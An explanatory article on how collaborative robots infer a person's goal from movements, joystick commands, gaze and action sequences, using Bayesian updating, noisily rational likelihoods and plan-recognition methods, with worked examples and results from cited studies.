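# Goal inference in human–robot collaboration: how robots infer what people want, and what happens when they act on it

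## What goal inference is and when a robot needs it

Goal inference is estimating a person's goal from what they do, and sometimes also from what they say. A robot that works beside people can use it to adjust its actions before anyone gives an instruction. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a person and a robot setting a table together. Suppose the glasses are at the near end of a shelf, the plates are at the far end, the cutlery is in a drawer, and nobody has settled who will carry what. The person starts to reach towards the shelf, and the robot has to choose what to fetch while her hand is still moving. If she is after the plates, the robot should fetch the glasses or the cutlery. If it goes for the plates as well, it will get in her way and may injure her.

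### Movements, actions, plans, goals and preferences

An observer can describe what a woman setting a table is doing in several ways. The movement is the path of her hand through space. The action is the step that the movement carries out, such as picking up a plate. Her plan is the order of steps she means to take, perhaps all the plates first and then the glasses, or one complete place at a time. Her goal is the state she is trying to bring about, a table ready for four people. She may also have a lasting preference, such as having the glasses on the left.

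A robot that confuses movements, goals and preferences will help badly. Someone who wanted to clean the shelf could make the same reach towards it, so the movement alone does not determine the goal. If somebody has moved the plates to another cupboard, a record of yesterday's movements is useless, but a robot that knows the goal still knows what to fetch. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) treats general preferences as applying across situations and goals as arising afresh in each one. A person who takes plastic cups tonight because children are coming has a goal for tonight, and a robot that stores it as a preference will bring plastic cups tomorrow too.

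Goals also vary in scope. Getting the plates onto the table is a goal, and so is having dinner ready. Liu and colleagues use the word narrowly, to mean the next task a person is heading for. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, arrange the research on a scale that runs from the next position of a hand and the path a person will take, through the spot where a tool should go and the current step of an assembly, to a strategy for the whole team, such as taking equal turns. They complain that the field applies "intention" and "goal" to almost all of these. Two systems described as inferring intentions may therefore infer quite different things.

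### What the robot calculates

Nobody can observe a goal directly, but a robot can keep a list of candidate goals, the ones it considers possible at a given moment, and assign a probability to each. These probabilities, which add up to one, are called the robot's belief. The term implies nothing about whether the robot has a mind.

Before the person's hand moves, the robot has a prior, its belief about the goal before the observation. If this person usually begins with the plates, the plates get a higher prior probability. The hand then moves past the glasses. For each candidate goal, the robot needs a likelihood, the probability of this movement if that were the person's goal. Someone reaching for the glasses would be unlikely to move past them, so the likelihood is low for the glasses and high for the plates. The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior and likelihood into the posterior,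 its belief after the observation. The posterior becomes the prior for the next camera image, and the robot repeats the calculation.

The likelihood is the probability of the movement given the goal, and it is easy to confuse with the probability of the goal given the movement. A movement can be very probable under one goal and still be no evidence for it, if it is just as probable under the other candidates. If the glasses and plates had stood together at the far end, the first half of the reach would not have helped the robot tell which of them she wanted.

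In much of this work, the likelihoods come from a planning model, which describes the available actions, their effects and the effort they take. For the table, it would include where everything stands, that a hand cannot pass through a closed door, and that a longer reach takes more effort. The program assumes a goal, uses the model to work out how a sensible person would pursue it, and compares the result with what the camera shows. Because people dawdle and take detours, the model usually treats them as noisily rational, meaning that they choose actions that serve their goal most of the time but not always.

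### Fixed, reactive and predictive robots

A robot can cooperate without inferring goals. Liu and colleagues distinguish three designs by what each robot learns about the person's choice, and when. For example, all three might begin with the same division of labour, in which the robot carries the plates and the person carries the glasses, but the person heads for the plates instead.

The fixed robot receives no information about her goal. It divides the work once, at the start, and does its own part whatever she does. It replans only if the plan breaks down. If she has already taken the plates, it removes them from its list and moves on to the next item. If they end up waiting at different jobs that each need both partners, it goes to where she is and replans from there.

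The reactive robot learns her goal only when she reaches it. It keeps moving towards the plates until she has reached them, then recalculates how to divide the remaining tasks. It can't act on a wrong guess about her current step because it doesn't guess, but it may already have crossed half the room unnecessarily.

The predictive robot revises its plan while her hand is still moving, turning towards the glasses as soon as the plates look like her target. It acts sooner than the reactive robot, but with less certainty about her goal. The time it saves is limited to the duration of the person's step. When she reaches for something within arm's length, a correct early guess saves a second at most; when she walks across a workshop for a part, it could save half a minute. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with virtual robots on a screen, teams with a predictive robot finished sooner than teams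 with either of the others, even when the robot had to infer the goal and sometimes got it wrong.

The vocabulary varies between authors. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) calls a robot reactive when it has complete knowledge of both the person's goal and how the person will pursue it, which is nearly the opposite of what Liu and colleagues mean. The next level up is a robot that is given the goal but must infer how the person will pursue it, and the highest is a robot that is given no goal. A robot that is told to "set the table" and has to infer only who will take the plates belongs on the middle level. One that sees a person enter the kitchen at six o'clock and must infer whether she wants dinner, tea or a clean floor belongs on the highest.

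### When inference is worth its risk

Goal inference has simpler alternatives. Hoffman and colleagues describe a person who places car parts for a robot to weld. The robot could wait for a command, or wait until the part is in place and act on its position and shape. It could also reason about the person, working out which stage of the assembly the team has reached and where the next part will probably go. Only the last approach lets it prepare before the part arrives.

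Telling the robot what to do is the most reliable method, and probably the best one for a single large task. But someone who must ask for every plate and fork has to supervise the robot as well as do her own work. Liu and colleagues write of people "unable or unwilling" to do this. Patel and Chernova argue that instructing a robot in every action does not scale to a household, and they cite user studies in which people preferred robots that learn habits by watching. They also cite research showing that good human teams coordinate largely without explicit instruction. That research is only suggestive here, because members of a practised team have far more information about one another than a new robot has about its user.

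A robot can also ask the person what she wants. Answering one question takes less effort than giving a stream of orders, but the question interrupts her, and her answer may come too late for the robot to help. Asking suits cases where the robot considers the possible goals about equally likely and a mistake would be serious. Repeated questions about whether she wants plates or glasses would soon become tiresome.

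A robot does not need to infer goals when the work follows an agreed schedule. Liu and colleagues concede this for manufacturing where someone has assigned and timed the work in advance, and they note that an earlier study found people in that setting prefer the robot to take the lead and give instructions. A robot also does not need to infer people's goals just to avoid bumping into them. Hoffman and colleagues find that most research systems for moving robots through crowds predict where a person will be in the next moment without considering why the person is walking.

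A robot needs goal inference when the order of the work isn't fixed, speaking is a burden, and help has to begin early to be useful. Even then, inference helps only if the person's first movements indicate the goal, which they often do. *Human Intention Inference Using Expectation Maximization Algorithm With Online Model Learning* (2016) describes a system that tracks a person's joints with a 3-D camera and estimates which object on a workbench the person is reaching for before the hand arrives. The system uses a model of arm motion learned from recorded reaches, and its estimates can be used directly to plan a robot path that avoids the arm. The layout of the room matters as much as the algorithm. Early movements are more informative when objects are farther apart, so a designer can sometimes gain more by rearranging the shelf than by improving the model.

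A robot that helps in the wrong way can create more work than it saves. Patel and Chernova propose to judge a robot by comparing what happens with what the person would have done alone. The robot gains points for saving effort and for meeting goals that would otherwise have gone unmet, and loses points when the person has to undo or redo something, so its score can be negative. They tested an earlier system that predicts where a person will next move household objects, using a language model to simulate the person. The extra work of putting things back exceeded the work saved by about 160 percent of the number of actions the simulated person would have taken without a robot. The exact figure deserves little weight because a simulated person may be fussier than a real one. But a robot that did nothing would have scored zero, and a useful assistant has to score higher than that.

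### Origins

Computer scientists were working on goal inference long before robots worked alongside people. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, described understanding an action as inferring the actor's goal and organising the actions into a plan. Their system, BELIEVER, was a psychological theory of how human observers do this. Kautz (1991) called plan recognition the inverse problem of plan synthesis, since a planner starts from a goal and produces actions, while a recogniser starts from actions and looks for the plan behind them. Early applications included story understanding, conversation and computer interfaces. One branch of this research is now called goal recognition, which Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, define in terms of a set of hypotheses about the goal, a model of the environment, and a sequence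 of observed behaviour.

Much of the classic work used logic to check whether the observed actions were necessary or sufficient for a goal, which leaves little room for indecisive behaviour. Later probabilistic versions could express degrees of confidence but needed the probability of each action under each goal, either supplied in advance or estimated from a large collection of recorded behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, derived those probabilities from the assumption that people act more or less rationally, and their 2009 paper developed the idea in full and tested it. Their method, which they call inverse planning, can handle a room it has no recordings of, because the planning model works out what a sensible person would do there.

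In the first of their 2009 experiments, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead, viewers rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where the latest step fitted both equally well, because they considered the route the dot had not taken. An inverse planning model that allowed for occasional changes of goal matched the viewers' ratings with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

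A much cruder rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two differed mainly in trials where the latest step was ambiguous and the earlier path was not. The crude rule takes almost no effort to program, so a robot builder should want evidence that an elaborate model does better on the task at hand. In another experiment, viewers had to predict the dot's route from a new starting point. An inverse planning model that allowed for intermediate stops reached 0.96 on this task, while an extension of the crude rule reached only 0.54.

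These figures measure agreement with human observers. They support the claim that people interpret one another's actions in roughly this way, at least in mazes, but they don't show how often a robot using the same method would correctly infer what a person wants in a real kitchen.

### The designer's steps

Patel and Chernova divide the work of an unprompted assistant into grounding (deciding what counts as a goal and which actions belong to it), anticipation and planning. For someone who has to build a collaborative robot, or judge one, the decisions come in roughly this order:

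1. Check that inference is needed. Compare the time the robot needs to get into position with the time the person's step takes, and ask whether a schedule or a spoken word would do.
2. Choose the candidate goals and their size. A goal that is missing from the list can never gain probability, however plainly the person pursues it.
3. Set the priors and find a source for the likelihoods. A planning model makes its assumptions visible. The main alternative is a neural network trained to map movements directly to goals; Hoffman and colleagues point out that this can capture more complicated patterns, but that good training data about people are hard to collect.
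4. Update the belief with each new observation, fast enough to leave the robot time to act.
5. Decide what the robot does while the belief is still divided. It can back the most likely goal, wait or ask. Sometimes it can do something useful under every candidate: in the table scene, fetching the cutlery is right whether the person wants the plates or the glasses.
6. Test the robot with people who can respond to it, against a reactive robot as well as a fixed one, and record times and errors separately from people's opinions. Recorded behaviour is a poor substitute. Patel and Chernova took two existing systems that scored above 0.6 on recordings, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, and found that both fell below 0.3 once a simulated person reacted to what the robot did.
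7. Provide for mistakes: how the robot detects that it has backed the wrong goal, how it gets out of the way, and how the person can correct it without having to stop work.

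## Calculating a belief about the goal from a person's movements

After each new camera image, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every candidate goal g:

P(g | movement) = P(movement | g) × P(g) ÷ S

P(g) is the prior, P(movement | g) is the likelihood, and S is the sum of P(movement | g)P(g) over all the candidates. Dividing by S makes the new probabilities add up to one. With two candidates, odds are often easier to use. If a cup and a plate start out equally likely, and the person makes a movement four times as probable for the cup as for the plate, the odds become four to one in favor of the cup, and the robot's belief in the cup rises to 0.80.

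Liu and colleagues simplify the likelihood by assuming that a person's next position depends only on their goal and current position. The robot can then discard the earlier path and store only its latest belief.

### The noisily rational likelihood

Liu and colleagues derive the likelihood from the assumption that people are noisily rational, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum did for their mazes:

P(next position | g, position) ∝ exp(β × V(next position))

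V is the value of a position to someone whose goal is g, and β is the rationality parameter. The exponential function turns differences in value into ratios of probability. If one step leaves the person a unit of value better off than another, she is 2.7 times as likely to take it when β is 1, and 20 times as likely when β is 3. When β is 0, every step is equally likely whatever her goal, so the robot learns nothing by watching. As β grows, the probability that she takes the best step approaches 1.

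The sign ∝, "proportional to", leaves out a division. To turn the exponential for a step into a probability, the robot must divide it by the sum of the exponentials for all the steps the person could have taken from where she stands, separately for each goal. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, write the sum out in full for a robot that moves among shoppers. The probability depends on which steps are available as well as on their values. If a person stands in a corner with only one way out, that step has probability 1 under every goal, so taking it is no evidence for any of them.

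### What a position is worth

Liu and colleagues calculate the value from the straight-line distance d between the person and the goal:

V = γ^d × U − c × (γ − γ^d) ÷ (1 − γ)

U is the reward for arriving. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks that reward with every unit of distance remaining. The running cost c is a penalty for travelling. When d is a whole number, the fraction equals γ + γ² + … + γ^(d−1), so c applies to every step except the last and is discounted more at each later step.

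Suppose γ is 0.9, U is 10 and c is 1. A position one unit from the goal is then worth 9.0 and a position two units away is worth 7.2, so moving from the second to the first gains 1.8. Moving from ten units away to nine gains less than 0.8. The same movement is therefore stronger evidence when the person is close to the goal. This suits people who wander at first and move more directly toward the goal at the end, but the robot learns least at the beginning of a long walk, when an early guess would save the most time.

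The formula can be rearranged as γ^d × (U + c ÷ (1 − γ)) minus a constant, which cancels when the robot divides by the sum over steps. The reward U and running cost c therefore affect the result only through the number in brackets, which β then multiplies. Recorded movements cannot separate U, c and β, because a large reward with a low β can predict exactly the same steps as a small reward with a high β. A designer may as well fix U and c and fit only β.

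As γ approaches 1, the value becomes minus c times the distance, plus a constant. Many systems use a value close to this. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a joystick command by the distance it gains toward the goal, minus a penalty for pushing hard. Using the distance gained instead of the distance left makes no difference after the division, because the current distance is the same for every available step.

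A straight-line distance doesn't include detours around furniture, so a person who walks around a table can appear to be heading for something else. A planning model can calculate the actual walking distance instead.

### A cup and a plate

Suppose that value is minus distance and that a person moves in unit steps north, south, east or west. She starts at (0,0). A cup stands at (4,3) and a plate at (4,−3), and the robot gives each a prior of 0.50.

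She steps east to (1,0). The distance to both objects falls from 5 to 4.24. At β = 1 the step has a probability of 0.45 under either goal, so the belief stays at 0.50. From (1,0) her options look like this:

| Next step | Distance to cup | Distance to plate | Probability if she wants the cup | Probability if she wants the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3.61 | 5.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| East | 3.61 | 3.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
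| South | 5.00 | 3.61 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| West | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

She steps north. The robot's belief that the cup is her goal becomes (0.40 × 0.50) ÷ (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50), which is 0.80. At β = 3, the two likelihoods would be 0.49 and less than 0.01, and the belief would rise to 0.98. At β = 0.2, they would be 0.28 and 0.22, and the belief would rise only to 0.57. How much the belief changes after one step therefore depends on the β that the designer chose.

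So far, a program that skipped the division would have given the same answers, because the layout is symmetrical and the sums for the two goals are equal. The mistake shows only when she steps back south to (1,0). From (1,1), that step has a probability of 0.45 if she wants the plate and 0.11 if she wants the cup, and at β = 1 the belief in the cup falls from 0.80 to about 0.5. Without the division, the program compares only the distances from her new position to the two goals, which are equal, so the belief stays at 0.80 even though she has just walked away from the cup.

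### Choosing β

β has no natural unit. A designer who measures distance in centimetres instead of metres needs a β a hundred times smaller to get the same predictions. It also depends on how often the robot updates. Someone who pushes a joystick in one direction for a second has made one decision, but a program that reads the joystick fifty times a second and multiplies the likelihoods will count fifty. A value copied from another system is therefore close to meaningless, and designers fit β to recordings made with their own equipment.

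One way to fit β is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the recorded choices most probable. Liu and colleagues used this method on the tasks that people chose in a pilot experiment and got 1.05. They used that value to select layouts for their main experiment, not to interpret motion, so it isn't a recommended value for a motion tracker. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, chose the β that minimised log-loss, a penalty that grows as the program gives less probability to the true goal, and got 0.045. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, tuned β on 1,968 recorded cursor paths with known goals and got 10. That is more than two hundred times Jain and Argall's value, but the two systems score behaviour on different scales,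 so the difference doesn't show whose participants were more rational.

If a designer has no recordings, a low guess for β is probably safer than a high one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in simulations that a fitted β worked better than a default of 1, especially when the simulated person made many mistakes, and that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Those simulations concerned learning what a person values, which is harder than choosing among listed goals, but overestimating β is harmful here for the same reason. At β = 3, a single absent-minded step north reduces the probability that the person wants the plate to 0.015, and the robot then needs good evidence to raise it again.

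The robot can also estimate β while it watches. Lu and colleagues keep a joint belief over pairs of a goal and one of three values of β (0.1, 0.5 or 1.5), and update all the pairs together. If the cup-and-plate robot began with 0.2, 1 and 3 as equally likely values of β, the two steps east and north would bring the belief in the cup to 0.84. They would also raise the probability of β = 3 from 0.33 to 0.47, because both steps were efficient. When a shopper stops to look at her phone, low values of β become more probable instead, and the robot's forecast of where she will go next spreads out. The extra calculation can still be fast. Lu and colleagues run their forecasts 125 times a second on a graphics processor.

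*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) estimates a separate β for each goal. A low estimate means the goal explains the person's motion poorly, and low estimates for every goal suggest that the person's actual goal is not on the robot's list.

### Setting the prior

Lu, Farhadi, Jain and their colleagues all start by giving every possible goal the same prior probability. This is easy to defend when the robot has no history with the person, but it isn't neutral, because adding any object to the list of possible goals, even one nobody ever touches, lowers the probability of the others.

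If there is a record of what the person has done before, the designer can set the prior by counting past choices. Suppose this person went to the plate first on eight evenings out of ten, so the prior for the plate is 0.80. The steps east and north at β = 1, only one of which is informative, then bring the belief in the cup only to 0.50, level with the plate. Adding a little to every count is wise, because a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero however the person moves. It is unclear how much a better prior would improve these systems, and Jain and Argall list this among the questions they left for later work.

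People also change their minds, and a belief that has reached 0.999 takes a long time to fall unless the calculation allows for this. Before counting each new observation, Jain and Argall's method takes a fraction Δ of every goal's probability and divides it equally among the other goals. They set Δ to 0.1, so with two candidate goals, a belief of 0.80 becomes 0.74 before the next movement is counted, and a belief of 1 becomes 0.90. Since Δ applies to each update, a designer has to match it to the update rate of the camera or joystick. At ten updates a second, a Δ of 0.1 amounts to expecting a change of goal about once a second.

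### Joystick commands

When a person steers a robot, as a wheelchair user might steer a robot arm with a joystick, the arm's position is poor evidence of the person's goal. If the robot is already helping, the arm drifts towards the goal the robot has guessed, and a program that treated this drift as the user's choice would confirm its own guess. Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, therefore count only the user's commands as observations.

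An alternative likelihood suits commands well. For each goal, the robot works out the movement it would make to help, and then scores how well the direction of the command matches:

P(command | g) ∝ exp(β × cos θ)

θ is the angle between the command and the help for g. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Jain and Argall use a score of this kind. Their text describes it as cosine similarity, but the formula they print gives the angle itself, which grows as the agreement falls, so a builder who copies the formula needs a minus sign.

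If the arm is at (1,0) and the user pushes due north, the command is 45 degrees from the help for the cup and 135 degrees from the help for the plate. At β = 1, a belief of 0.50 in the cup rises to 0.80. Oddly, a push straight at the cup is weaker evidence and raises the belief only to 0.73, because that push is at a right angle to the direction of the plate, while a push due north points partly away from the plate.

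The score can be calculated without a map of distances, as long as there is a helpful movement for each goal. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) take these movements from programs trained on human demonstrations, one for each object. They found that matching only the latest command made the inference fluctuate with every twitch of the hand, while matching the last six commands gave a smoother result that responded slowly to a change of goal. Their likelihood is a weighted mixture of both.

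Farhadi and colleagues score both the size and the direction of the command, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. With their β of 10 and angles in radians, one push due north from (1,0) would favour the cup by about 60,000 to 1, which is far more confidence than a single push justifies. They average each result with earlier ones and then recalibrate the probabilities against recordings. On 194 cursor paths not used in the fitting, the most likely goal was correct in 74.6 percent of cases after a quarter of the path, 91.2 percent after half and 98.7 percent after three quarters. These are good results for 2026, though inferring goals is easier on a flat screen than in a kitchen. Even in this easier setting, a robot that acted after a quarter of the path would have moved towards the wrong object about one time in four.

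More data will not remove all of the early errors. At (0,0), a robot that knew the user wanted the cup would move diagonally. If the joystick allows only north, south, east and west, her best command is east whether she wants the cup or the plate, so even a perfectly rational command reveals nothing about her goal. Aronson and Admoni show that this happens constantly with real arms, which move in six dimensions while a simple joystick controls two at a time. The user works through the dimensions in turn, and while she adjusts one that needs the same movement for either goal, the robot cannot help with the others. They also prove that when users can give any command, a larger penalty for a wrong movement makes a noisily rational user more likely to give the command that distinguishes the goals, and the robot's expected loss shrinks towards zero.

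### Gaze

People usually look at an object before they reach for it. *TAVIS* (2026), a benchmark for robots with movable cameras, cites psychological studies showing a lead of roughly 400 to 600 milliseconds. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) measured longer leads in recordings of people demonstrating tasks through a robot. In one task, the gaze settled on the target an average of 949 milliseconds before the robot began to move. In a table-clearing task, it settled on the next object a median of 1,667 milliseconds before the gripper closed, but that interval can include part of the reach.

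Forecasts based on gaze can be made earlier than those based on movement, but they can be less accurate. *Gaze Prompts* compared forecasts of where a ball would arrive and found an average error of 420 pixels for those made as the gaze settled and 118 pixels for those made at the start of movement. The difference is partly due to the gaze forecasts being made further in advance.

Gaze is a more reliable sign of a person's goal in some activities than in others. Aronson and Admoni cite a study of sandwich making in which people looked at the target in 87 percent of their reaches. People who steer a robot spend much of their time watching the robot instead, and they can finish a task without ever looking at the object, particularly when they have done the task before.

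Gaze-tracking equipment also introduces errors. According to *GEAR* (2025), which describes a robot that fetches assembly parts when a worker looks at them, most eye trackers are too inaccurate at estimating the 3D point of gaze for reliable robot control. *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras* (2026) tested a system that turned a page of instructions when the reader's gaze indicated readiness for the next page. It worked less than half the time for four of 17 participants. Sunlight and reflections from glasses caused some of the camera's errors, and three people rarely looked back at the robot's face.

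Studies disagree about whether gaze predicts a person's goal better than joystick control does. *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation* (Aronson, AlMutlak and Admoni, 2021) found that predictions from gaze were better than predictions from control input. An earlier analysis by Razin and Feigh, which Aronson and Admoni discuss, found that the robot's motion predicted the task more accurately than gaze, and that adding gaze did not improve the prediction. Both findings may be right, because gaze helps most while the commands fit several goals equally well and adds little once they point at one object.

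A designer can avoid part of the problem by asking the user to look on purpose. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), people operating a simulated arm looked at a target and then confirmed it. They finished sooner than with a joystick and reported less workload, but placed objects less precisely. Confirming the target amounts to giving an instruction, so the robot has almost nothing left to infer. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) still lists timely and accurate estimation of intention from natural, unprompted gaze as a major challenge.

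### Combining the evidence

With Bayes' rule, the robot can easily combine several kinds of evidence by calculating a likelihood for each and multiplying them. Suppose a person at (1,0) looks at the cup, which she does with probability 0.6 if she wants the cup and 0.3 if she wants the plate. The look doubles the odds from her step north at β = 1, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, and raises the belief in the cup from 0.80 to 0.89.

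The multiplication assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent given the goal, which is rarely quite true. If a bright cup catches someone's eye, they may also drift towards it, and the robot will then count the same distraction twice as evidence that they want it.

Jain and Argall tested the method with 12 novices and a robot arm. One version of their program used only the arm's distance from each object. The other also multiplied in a measure of how closely the user's commands matched the help the robot would give for each goal. When the program's inferences guided the robot's assistance, people finished their tasks significantly faster with the second version.

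They also replayed 30 recorded movements of the arm to the same participants and asked them to name the target. The program that used both kinds of evidence was correct and confident more of the time than the human observers, who were more willing to say they were unsure. A rival method, which scored the whole path by its efficiency for each goal, tended to identify the goal sooner when novices drove the arm. But when the driver switched to another object partway, this method often gave the wrong object a high probability.

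The best evidence on combining gaze with a joystick is Aronson and Admoni's own user study, in which people steered a robot arm towards one of two cups. When gaze gave an early prediction, using both sources got help to the user sooner than using the joystick alone, and the trials took less time and fewer commands. Gaze alone did badly. In many trials it never provided enough information to identify the cup, and in some a feedback loop made the assistance progressively worse. A cautious likelihood such as 0.6 against 0.3 suits gaze evidence this unreliable, because a single glance can then shift the belief early while the joystick commands still determine the final result.

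## Inferring goals from longer sequences of actions

A person's distance to an object is a good guide to their goal when they want to pick it up, but a poor one in cooking or assembly, where people do several things in order and some of them lead away from the finished result. Someone who wants tea may walk past the tea bags to fill the kettle, and a program that scores her actions by her distance to the tea bags would count that walk as evidence that she doesn't want tea.

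Longer tasks also share steps. Soup and pasta both start with a pan of water, so a robot can watch that entire stage without learning which one the person is making. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) describes the same difficulty in a puzzle where a program watches someone stack lettered blocks and has to infer the word. Words that contain an E have many moves in common because they all involve moving the E block.

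A robot can deal with both problems by estimating how much work remains instead of how much distance. This requires a planning model of the whole task. Besides each action's effects and the work it takes, the model must include the action's preconditions (the kettle must be full before it can boil). It represents a goal as a set of facts that must be true at the end. Given a goal, a program called a planner searches for the sequence of actions that achieves it with the least work, so nobody has to write out every way of making tea.

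### Comparing the cheapest plans

Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method keeps a goal as a candidate if at least one of its lowest-cost plans contains the observed actions in the observed order. The plan can include other actions in between, so it doesn't matter if the camera misses some. In one of their block puzzles, the possible words were "year", "yeast" and "tray", and the lowest-cost plan for each had a cost of 14. When the plan had to include the observed moves, the cost stayed at 14 for "tray" but rose for the other two, so the program kept only "tray".

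Under this rule, a single detour can rule out the goal the person is actually pursuing. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) gives the example of someone who wanders across a grid towards one of six destinations. Her path does not fit a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 rule would discard all six.

The 2010 method replaces the rule with a probability. For each goal g, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. Subtracting the second cost from the first gives a difference Δ, and a logistic function turns the difference into a likelihood:

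P(observed actions | g) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × Δ))

β is the rationality parameter, as before. If the observed actions make the goal cheaper to reach, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half. If they are a detour, Δ is positive and the likelihood is below one half.

Suppose a person fills the kettle, and the robot considers tea and soup equally likely. The minimum cost of making tea is 8 with the kettle and 12 with a pan, so Δ for tea is −4. The minimum cost of making soup is 15 with the kettle and 12 without it, so Δ for soup is 3. At β = 0.5, the likelihoods are 0.88 for tea and 0.18 for soup. Bayes' rule then gives tea a probability of 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.18), or 0.83.

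Steps shared by several goals need no special treatment. If soup and pasta both require filling a pan with water, that action has a likelihood of 1 under either goal. When the robot sees a person do it, its belief shifts away from toast but not between soup and pasta.

Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method compares the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that does not, rather than with the best plan overall. They show why this matters with the example of a person who can move only along the lines of a grid. She has three destinations ahead of her, one straight ahead and the others off to the left and right, and she steps forward. That step is on a shortest route to each destination, so a comparison with the best plan overall would find no difference between them. But a shortest route to the left or right destination could also have started with a sideways step, while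 a shortest route to the one straight ahead could not. The method therefore raises the probability of the destination straight ahead.

The method is an approximation because it compares only the best plan that contains the observed actions with the best plan that does not. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed action, the likelihood should be about one quarter, but the formula gives one half. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this. The error could be serious for a job like laying a table, where the steps can come in almost any order and a goal has many equally good plans.

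The method runs a planner twice for each goal, and a robot that follows the action as it happens must repeat those runs after each new observation. Ramírez and Geffner timed the method on a simulated kitchen with 63 actions and three goals (breakfast, lunch and dinner). A planner that guarantees an optimal plan took between 78 and 488 seconds per problem. One that stops at the first plan took less than two seconds and was just as accurate. The true goal ranked first or tied for first in 88 percent of problems when a tenth of the actions were visible, and in all problems when half or more were visible, although two goals sometimes tied.

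The quick planner did much worse on a block puzzle with 20 words. It took about 53 seconds, and with a tenth of the moves visible, the true word never ranked first, even in a tie. With exact costs, the true word always ranked first, but it tied with five others on average, and the calculation took about 20 minutes. A current computer would be much faster, but the work still grows with the number of goals. The 2009 paper also describes a faster method that estimates costs from a simplified version of the problem, without any search. On similar word puzzles, it took less than half a second, and its list of surviving goals overlapped with the exact one by 74 to 94 percent.

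### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Comparing complete plans works for people who know how to reach their goal and occasionally take a detour. But people also start things without thinking them through, such as cooking pasta before checking whether they have anything to go with it.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, study this with a maze that contains three gems, several locked doors, and keys that work only once. In one example, the player wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. He uses his only key on the first door and is stuck. Anyone watching can tell he wanted the blue gem. But no plan now leads to it, and when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a version of Ramírez and Geffner's method on this example, it ended up giving all three gems the same probability.

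Their own method uses a simulated person who plans in bursts. Before each burst, the program draws a random limit on how many possible situations the simulated person may consider, 38 on average. The search favours situations that look close to the goal. When the search reaches the limit, the simulated person carries out the partial plan, then plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. A simulated person who plans this way can easily waste a key on the first door, because opening it leads closer to the gem.

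To infer the goal, the program works backwards from what it sees. The algorithm is called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, and it runs as follows:

1. Create a set of hypotheses, ten for each possible goal in the main tests. Each hypothesis consists of a goal and a plan, which is empty at first.
2. When the person acts, extend the hypothetical plans that have run out, using the limited planner. Leave the others alone.
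3. Multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed situation, given the situation that the hypothesis predicted. A hypothesis that had the player turning left loses most of its weight when he turns right.
4. Add up the weights for each goal. A goal's share of the total is its probability.
5. When a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, copy the good ones and drop the bad ones. The program can also try out goals close to the person's present position, or rewrite a plan from the point where it parted from the person's actual path.

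The last step can bring back a goal that the program dropped too early, and the program needs this step to infer goals from badly mistaken plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found the rewriting hard to tune and sometimes slow, so they left it out of the tests in the table below. Simulated players who planned imperfectly produced the paths in these tests. Accuracy is how often the goal that the program rated most likely halfway through a path was correct.

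| Task | Possible goals | Accuracy, planning in bursts | Accuracy, comparing complete plans | Seconds per step, planning in bursts | Seconds per step, comparing complete plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 50% | 100% | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 75% | 70% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Block words | 5 | 90% | 100% | 4.4 | 38.9 |
| Computer break-ins | 20 | 80% | 100% | 26.6 | 330 |

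Comparing complete plans was more accurate in three of the four tasks, but took three to twelve times as long. Its advantage is partly due to the choice of tasks, since in most of them the player can undo any mistake. It also recovered slowly from a wrong inference. When a player in the maze went back for a key he had missed, the program kept favouring the wrong gem for several steps.

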